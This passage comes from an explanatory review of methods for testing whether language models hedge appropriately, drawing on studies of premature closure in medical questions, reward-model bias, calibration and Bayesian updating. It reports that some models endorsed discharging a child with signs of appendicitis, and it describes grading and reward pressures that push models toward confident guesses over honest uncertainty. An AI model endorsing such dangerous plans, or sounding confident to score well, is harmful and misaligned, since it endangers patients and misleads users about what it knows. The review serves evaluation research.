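The list also has a rule that ignores a hedging word if "not" or a similar word appears within the three words before it. The rule prevents some mistakes, but it would also ignore "likely" in "It is not likely that one cause explains the collapse".

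If one listed hedging word is enough to classify an answer as hedged, longer answers are more likely to be classified that way by accident. Suppose each sentence has a 10% chance of containing a listed word for some unrelated reason. A three-sentence answer would then have a 27% chance of counting as hedged by accident, and a 20-sentence answer an 88% chance. A model could seem more careful just because it wrote more. Counting these words is still a quick way to choose which answers people should read first.

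### Choosing an answer when none is right

Doctors use the term premature closure for committing to a diagnosis before gathering enough information. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether five leading models do something similar. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and removed the correct option from half of them. The instructions allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, but the models still chose a wrong option on 55% to 81% of the altered questions. The range was 53% to 82% on a similar set of questions from African medical schools.

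The researchers also tested open-ended answers, using 861 HealthBench conversations for which physicians had written the marking criteria and 191 adversarial requests that physicians had designed to draw out unsafe answers. Each cell in the table gives the rate of premature closure with an ordinary prompt, then with a safety prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the safety prompt instructed models to abstain unless highly confident. For open-ended ones, it instructed them to express uncertainty when they lacked information and to recommend immediate care when a case might be urgent.

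| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

The HealthBench rates average 30%, but that figure combines very different kinds of question. When a question lacked important details and seemed low-risk, the models answered without asking for more information 81% of the time on average. When details were missing and there were signs of an emergency, they failed to respond with suitable caution only 19% of the time. Another 250 questions gave enough information to answer directly, so doing so never counted as premature closure.

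The remaining 250 questions are the most relevant to hedging, because a good answer would have hedged or asked for clarification. The models gave confident answers to roughly 30% of them, a figure inferred from the other averages.

The safety prompts helped every model. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered MedQA questions, but it also became less accurate on the questions that still had a correct option. The other four models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on those questions on average. On the HealthBench questions with enough information, the safety prompt didn't make the models any more likely to ask for clarification or refer the patient elsewhere.

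An evaluator could use the same test on a prompt that tells a model to mention expert disagreement about causes. If model B hedged on 60 contested and 10 settled questions without the prompt, and on 80 contested and 30 settled questions with it, the model would be hedging more often without getting better at telling contested questions from settled ones.

Language models also graded the open-ended results. GPT-5.4 was the main judge, and it gave its own answers the lowest HealthBench rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was a second judge, and the two agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.69), but both graded their own answers as well as their competitors'.

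These results show that models often commit to an answer even when they are allowed not to, and that instructions can change how often they do it. They are much weaker evidence about how models handle disputed events. An expert who saw a MedQA question without its correct option could be certain that every remaining option was wrong, so the right response is to reject them all confidently rather than hedge. Many of the HealthBench questions become answerable once the patient supplies more details, but no detail a user could supply would settle what caused the Bronze Age collapse. Abstaining was the right response to the altered MedQA questions, but it would be unhelpful for a disputed event because the user needs to hear the rival accounts.

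Some of the adversarial requests have even less to do with uncertainty. In one, the user told the model to write notes sending home a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis. Handler and colleagues report that Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed this dangerous plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis.

The models' rankings also change between columns. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of the five on MedQA and the lowest on the adversarial requests. If the tendency to commit too soon varies this much within medicine, a medical score is a poor guide to how a model will answer questions about history or economics.

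### Why models might sound decisive

Preference tuning is one plausible cause. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then tune the language model to produce answers that score well. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so reward models learn to score confident ones higher.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how hedging affects the way five reward models rank answers. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others direct. An unbiased reward model with knowledge of the subject would rank the answers in this order: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. All five models ranked direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one also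 fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

This is good evidence that the pressure exists, but it doesn't show how much the pressure changes the language models people use. The questions also had known answers, like those in mathematics and general knowledge tests. On a contested question, no direct answer should rank first, so a reward model that ranked "drought caused it" above "historians disagree about the main cause" would be making a mistake that this experiment couldn't detect.

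Benchmark grading may also contribute. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and others that scoring only for accuracy encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. This explains why models answer when unsure, but not why they sound sure, because "I think it was drought" would earn the same point as "It was drought" unless the grader marks down the hedge.

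Some graders penalise hedging, including IBE-Eval, the tool for scoring explanations. Developers also use reward models to choose the best of several answers and to filter training data, so the bias that Fein and colleagues found could affect those steps too. An evaluator can check any judge by giving it two versions of the same answer, one hedged and one direct. A good judge would score the hedged version higher on contested questions and the direct version higher on settled ones.

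The instructions in a test can have a similar effect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Ulmer and others, which found that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. But researchers often ask for decisiveness. They requested a "clear, direct" response in the ordinary prompt for the open-ended medical tests, and told models to answer "concisely" in the study of incomplete questions. Those instructions may have caused some of the missing hedges.

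Running the paired test with the same prompts before and after preference tuning would help to separate these causes. Suppose a model hedged on 70 contested and 30 settled questions before tuning, and on 50 contested and 10 settled questions afterwards. The tuning would have made it more decisive, but no worse at telling the two kinds of question apart. If it instead hedged on 40 contested and 30 settled questions afterwards, the tuning would have removed hedges only from the contested questions, where readers needed them.

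## Testing whether the strength of a hedge fits the evidence

A model can be right to hedge a claim but hedge it too strongly or too weakly. "Drought very likely caused the Bronze Age collapse" and "drought may have caused it" both express some doubt, but the same evidence can't justify both levels of doubt. To test the strength of a hedge, an evaluator has to convert the wording into a number and then compare that number with a benchmark. The second step is harder for a contested event, because no one has a verified answer to use as the benchmark.

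### Turning words into numbers

The oldest method is to ask people what probability they attach to a phrase and average their answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several such studies and puts "very likely" at 0.85, "quite likely" at 0.72, "somewhat likely" at 0.59 and "not likely" at 0.21. These figures are less precise than they look, because the original studies measured different things. For "likely", one study gave a mean of 0.72 and another gave a range from 0.55 to 0.85, so the compilers took the midpoint. A third used a scale from 1 to 7, which they converted to probabilities.

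An average can also misrepresent how an individual reader understands a hedge. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe.

A list of phrases won't cover sentences such as "if memory serves, it was drought", so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people rate whole sentences. Four models answered 200 factual questions at several levels of confidence, and five people rated how confident each of 10,000 sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the average rating. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it directly for a rating.

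That 7-point error applies only to sentences on which people broadly agreed. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings that fell too far from the average for a sentence's intended level of confidence, then kept only sentences with at least three ratings left. This reduced 50,000 ratings to 12,762 and 10,000 sentences to 1,622. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but others may have come from careful readers who understood a phrase differently. The researchers accept that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

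*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the spread of readings instead of reducing them to an average. Three small models stood in for human readers. Each model rated an answer three times, and the researchers fitted a curve to the nine ratings. The curve's mean gives the usual reading, and its width shows how much the readings differ.

A panel of models is cheap, but its readings may not vary in the same ways as people's. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models gave probability words roughly the same numbers as people did, but their prior beliefs about a statement distorted their readings much more than people's did. A panel trained on many articles about drought might therefore read "drought possibly caused the collapse" as more confident than "earthquakes possibly caused the collapse". Replacing the causes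 with labels such as "cause A" would reduce this problem.

Each claim in a long answer needs its own score. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a language model judges how decisively each claim is worded.

### Consistency and evidence are different targets

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 20 times for the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse, and 19 of the answers say it was "almost certainly" drought. That wording matches the model's consistency, since it gives the same answer 95% of the time. But if the evidence supports only a 50% chance that drought was the main cause, the wording is much too strong. If the same 19 answers had described the odds as "about even", their wording would have matched the evidence but not the model's consistency.

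Liu and Cohan (2026, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*) tested whether the uncertainty markers a model uses match how consistently it answers. They told 13 models to give brief answers to questions from 11 datasets, with at most one uncertainty marker per sentence. For each sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model count how many contradicted it. If 3 out of 20 contradicted "it was probably Lima", the answering model's confidence in that sentence would be 85%. Averaging this figure over all of that model's sentences with "probably" gives its average confidence when it uses the word.

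This method checks only whether a model uses a word like "probably" consistently, not whether it uses the word as people do. The results were mixed. Within one dataset, a marker's average predicted the model's confidence on new questions with a typical error of 8 to 16 points, depending on the model. Between datasets, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points, with GPT-5's rising from 11 to 26.

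Most models also ranked their markers in a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Qwen3-32B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across datasets when the researchers treated "no hedge" as a marker, but 0.27 when they left it out. A reader could therefore learn much more from whether this model hedged than from whether it chose "probably" or "possibly".

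A low error in this test isn't always a good sign, because a model can be easy to predict when all its hedges mean nearly the same thing. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, but the confidence levels behind its markers were also among the most tightly bunched.

### Wording and correct answers

When a question has a known answer, an evaluator can check whether confident answers are right more often. Tao and colleagues did this with two measures, one of which was expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers by confidence, found the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model answered 100 questions, each with 80% confidence, and got 50 right, its error would be 0.30.

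The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer is worded more confidently than every wrong one.

The table shows results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each cell gives the result with a plain prompt, then with an instruction to hedge when unsure.

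| Model | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 → 0.43 | 0.50 → 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a lot and GPT-5 hardly at all, and newer models may respond differently. An evaluator should test models with and without the instruction, since ordinary users rarely ask a model to hedge.

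Tao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose hedges that matched its own consistency, then tested whether the hedges matched its accuracy. The calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on one set of questions, but only from 0.78 to 0.76 on SimpleQA. Before this training, a confidence score based on the model's consistency was off by 0.49 on SimpleQA, so hedges that matched its consistency perfectly would still have misled readers about its accuracy.

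*MRI-Eval* (Radau, 2026) tested four models on 1,365 questions about MRI physics and one manufacturer's scanners. Without answer options, three leading models got about 60% right and Llama 3.3 got 37%. Across all 5,460 answers, hedging predicted errors only about as well as chance for every model (AUC of about 0.50), so someone operating a scanner could not have used the wording to decide which answers to check.

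If a model rarely hedges, its AUC will be near 0.50 even when its hedges help identify wrong answers. Suppose a model hedged in 4% of its wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. Hedges would be four times as common in wrong answers, but the AUC would be only 0.515. An evaluator should also report how often the model hedged and how often the hedged answers were wrong.

Marking errors could also have weakened the measured relationship. A single model, Grok, marked the answers. In a check of 136 answers, it agreed with a human on 90%, and in nearly all the disagreements Grok rejected an answer that the human accepted. Errors at that rate would be unlikely to hide a strong relationship.

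Yeh and colleagues tried to correct the wording after a model had answered. They used 30% of a benchmark's questions to compare how confident the answers sounded to a panel of three models with how often the answers were right. If answers that sounded 90% confident to the panel were right only 60% of the time, another model rewrote them using phrases that the panel read as about 60% confident. In tests on five open models and three benchmarks, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. Human readers might see a smaller improvement, because the same panel judged the wording before and after.

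The method also reduced a second error measure, faithfulness divergence, by up to 66%. This measure penalises a confident wrong answer more when readers agree on how confident it sounds. An evaluator who relied on it alone could reward vague wording, because a phrase that readers interpret in different ways gets a lighter penalty.

A correction learned on one benchmark also helped on the other two. Applying such a correction to contested events would still be risky, because a model's accuracy on trivia doesn't measure the strength of the evidence for drought.

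### Confidence that doesn't add up

A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use this example in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that evaluators should also check whether a model's confidence follows the laws of probability.

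One of the researchers' checks used two-step questions, such as who wrote an opera and then where that person was born. Giving the model the answer to the first step should make the question easier. But a Qwen model's confidence, measured by how well 16 sampled answers agreed, fell on 31% of the questions when it was given that answer. Some of those falls could be chance, because 16 samples give only a rough estimate.

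Matta and colleagues suggest that results like this may arise because the model's beliefs are inconsistent or because agreement between samples is a poor measure of them. A model's answers vary because its tokens are drawn at random. This variation isn't guaranteed to match the model's doubt about the world, though researchers usually assume the two are proportional.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number didn't solve the problem. It gave figures near 100% so often that its confidence in different answers to the same question added up to about 600% on average, when the total should have been 100%.

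Checking whether a model's probabilities are consistent suits contested events because it doesn't require a known correct answer. An evaluator could ask a model, in separate conversations, how likely it is that drought was the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse, that invasion was, and that earthquakes were. If the answers were 70%, 60% and 40%, they would total more than 100%, so at least one must be too high. Answers of 98%, 1% and 1% would pass the check even if the evidence didn't justify that much confidence in drought.

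### Four substitutes for an answer key

To find out whether the figures fit the evidence, an evaluator needs something to stand in for the missing answer.

| Substitute | What the evaluator compares the wording with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert probabilities | The average probability that experts give each account | Archaeologists rate rival accounts of the Bronze Age collapse |
| Questions that later resolve | What investigators eventually find | A blackout still under investigation |
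| Synthetic cases | A probability calculated from stated numbers | An invented fire with known base rates |
| Changed evidence | The model's own answer before the change | The same documents with one added or removed |

### Expert probabilities and the Brier score

Suppose experts give three rival accounts of an event probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on average, and only one account can be true. A model's answer, once converted to numbers, gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how far a set of probabilities is from what turned out to be true:

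Brier score = sum over all accounts of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the true account and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. If the second account is true, the model scores 0.9² + (0.05 − 1)² + 0.05², or 1.715. The table compares this model with one that matches the experts.

| True account | Probability according to experts | Score for 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | Score for 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
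|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1.715 | 0.78 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1.715 | 0.98 |
| Expected score | | 0.865 | 0.62 |

Nobody knows which account is true, so the evaluator calculates an expected score by weighting each row by the experts' probability. The confident model's expected score is 0.245 worse than if it had matched the experts' probabilities. This difference is the sum of the squared gaps between the two sets of probabilities (0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15²). Even a model that gave each account one chance in three would do better, with an expected score of 0.667.

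Differences between readers also affect this score. Suppose a model writes "I believe it was the first account". One reader takes this as 30% and another as 70%, and both divide the rest equally between the other two accounts. The average reading, 50%, has an expected score of 0.625, which is almost as good as matching the experts. But each reader's actual reading has an expected score of 0.685, which is worse. It is therefore better to score each reading separately and average the scores.

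When several causes could all have contributed to an event, as with the First World War, the evaluator would instead ask experts how likely it is that each one did, and score each cause separately.

A more serious objection is that experts may share an error. Doctors once widely blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and a test based on a 1980 survey of them would have given a worse score to anyone who suspected a bacterium. In the example above, suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A model that gave those figures would have an expected score of 0.80 on the experts' test and would rank below a model that copied the experts' less accurate figures, which would score 0.62.

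Asking more experts doesn't help if they all learned from the same sources. The model probably learned from those sources too, so its agreement with the experts isn't independent evidence that they are right.

### Waiting for an answer

When a dispute is settled, a model's earlier estimates can be checked against the outcome. Before the expert panel on the 2025 Iberian blackout reported, for example, an evaluator could have recorded the probability a model assigned to each proposed cause, and later scored those probabilities against the panel's findings. This could expose an error that experts shared, provided the findings rested on new evidence such as equipment records. If the same experts had merely settled on one of their earlier opinions, the findings could contain the same error.

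One resolved question provides very little evidence about which model is better. With the probabilities in the table, the overconfident model would score better than the well-judged one half the time, because it does so whenever the first account turns out to be true. It would take about 25 questions like this for the expected gap between the two models' scores to reach twice its standard error.

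The questions that eventually get answered may also be unusual. Investigators can recover records from a power grid, but nobody is likely to find comparable records of the Bronze Age collapse. The evaluator has to use a model that finished training before the answer came out and stop it from searching the web.

### Calculating the right probability

In a synthetic case, the evaluator invents both the event and the numbers. Suppose a lighthouse burns down. Of 100 similar fires, 50 started with lightning, 30 with arson and 20 with a faulty lamp. Investigators find spilled oil, which they also found after 5 of the lightning fires, 15 of the arson fires and 10 of the lamp fires. The probability of arson is therefore 15 in 30, or 50%. "Very likely arson", which readers take to mean about 85%, would be too strong.

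The calculation doesn't use expert opinion, so a shared error can't affect it. Researchers have also used calculated answers to judge training methods. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), researchers decoded choices from inside two fine-tuned models. One model's choices were close to the choices given by Bayes' theorem, while the other's were further from them, particularly in cases that model got wrong.

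Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used synthetic cases to test how models choose their words. They gave nine models lists of 100 risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood next year, drawn from distributions with known properties. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how certain the estimate was. A score of 1 meant that stronger phrases always went with higher values.

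GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. Most of the models were much smaller than GPT-5.4. Giving the models the exact values instead of the lists didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic. GPT-5.4's likelihood phrases were also close to what experts mean by them, with an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.24 to 0.41 for the other models checked.

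The low scores for certainty may overstate the problem. All the distributions were fairly narrow. Around a risk of 55%, the standard deviation ranged from about 7 points in the least certain case to under 2 in the most certain. A model could reasonably call all those estimates "somewhat certain", but models lost points for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

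The main weakness of synthetic cases is that they supply numbers that aren't available for real events. Evidence about the Bronze Age includes pollen samples and burnt cities, but nobody can look up how often drought leads to a city being burnt. A model might therefore handle the lighthouse case perfectly and still misjudge the archaeological evidence.

### Changing the evidence

The evaluator can also give a model a set of documents, ask how likely each account is, and repeat the question in a new conversation with one document added. Suppose the model starts with the experts' probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new document is four times as likely to exist if the second account is true as if either of the others is. Multiplying 0.3 by 4 and rescaling the probabilities to total 1 gives 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11. Even if nobody knows the exact factor, the model's confidence in the second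 account should rise.

Repeating a document, adding an irrelevant one, or changing the order of the documents should not change how strongly a model hedges, because none of these adds evidence. A model that became more confident each time it read the same report would be responding to repetition.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes two checks of this kind. One moved the same piece of evidence to different positions to see whether it had more effect when it came first. The other used pairs of results that differed only in whether they supported or refuted a claim. The effect of reading both results should equal the two separate effects combined. For a version of Qwen3 that didn't reason first, the effect of reading both was typically off by a factor of nearly six in the odds. Further training improved this, but a model could still forecast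 well on questions that later resolved and update inconsistently.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models in five families updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. But it tested models that had only been pretrained, with no preference tuning, so chatbots may behave differently.

A model can start from the same estimate twice and revise it by different amounts when given the same new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), researchers brought models to the same estimate in two ways and then showed them the same 16 new observations. In five of the six models run locally, the estimate reached one way moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the estimate reached the other way. "Probably drought" could therefore describe a view that one new study would overturn or a view that would survive several. Intelligence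 agencies report likelihood and confidence separately, as the CIA did in its low-confidence assessment of COVID-19's origin, and an evaluator should ask models for both.

This test would show whether a model abandons the experts' view when the evidence changes to contradict it, but not whether the model's starting point was right. A model that had learned the experts' mistaken 0.5 could pass by adjusting it correctly. Removing evidence works best with invented events, where the model can't fill the gap from memory.

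### Overconfidence or a simplicity bias?

A model that overstates the case for a single cause may be overconfident about everything. To separate the two, an evaluator can write synthetic cases in which the best-supported account has a calculated probability of 60%, and make it a one-cause account in half of them and a two-cause account in the rest. Suppose readers interpret two models' wording like this:

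| Best-supported account | Correct probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | 60% | 85% | 85% |
| Two causes | 60% | 85% | 55% |

Model A is overconfident however many causes there are, while Model B is overconfident only when there is one, as it would be if it had a simplicity bias in confidence. Readers could also produce this pattern if they take the same hedge as weaker when it applies to two causes. To check, the evaluator should have them rate sentences such as "it was very likely A" and "it was very likely A and B", with no story attached.
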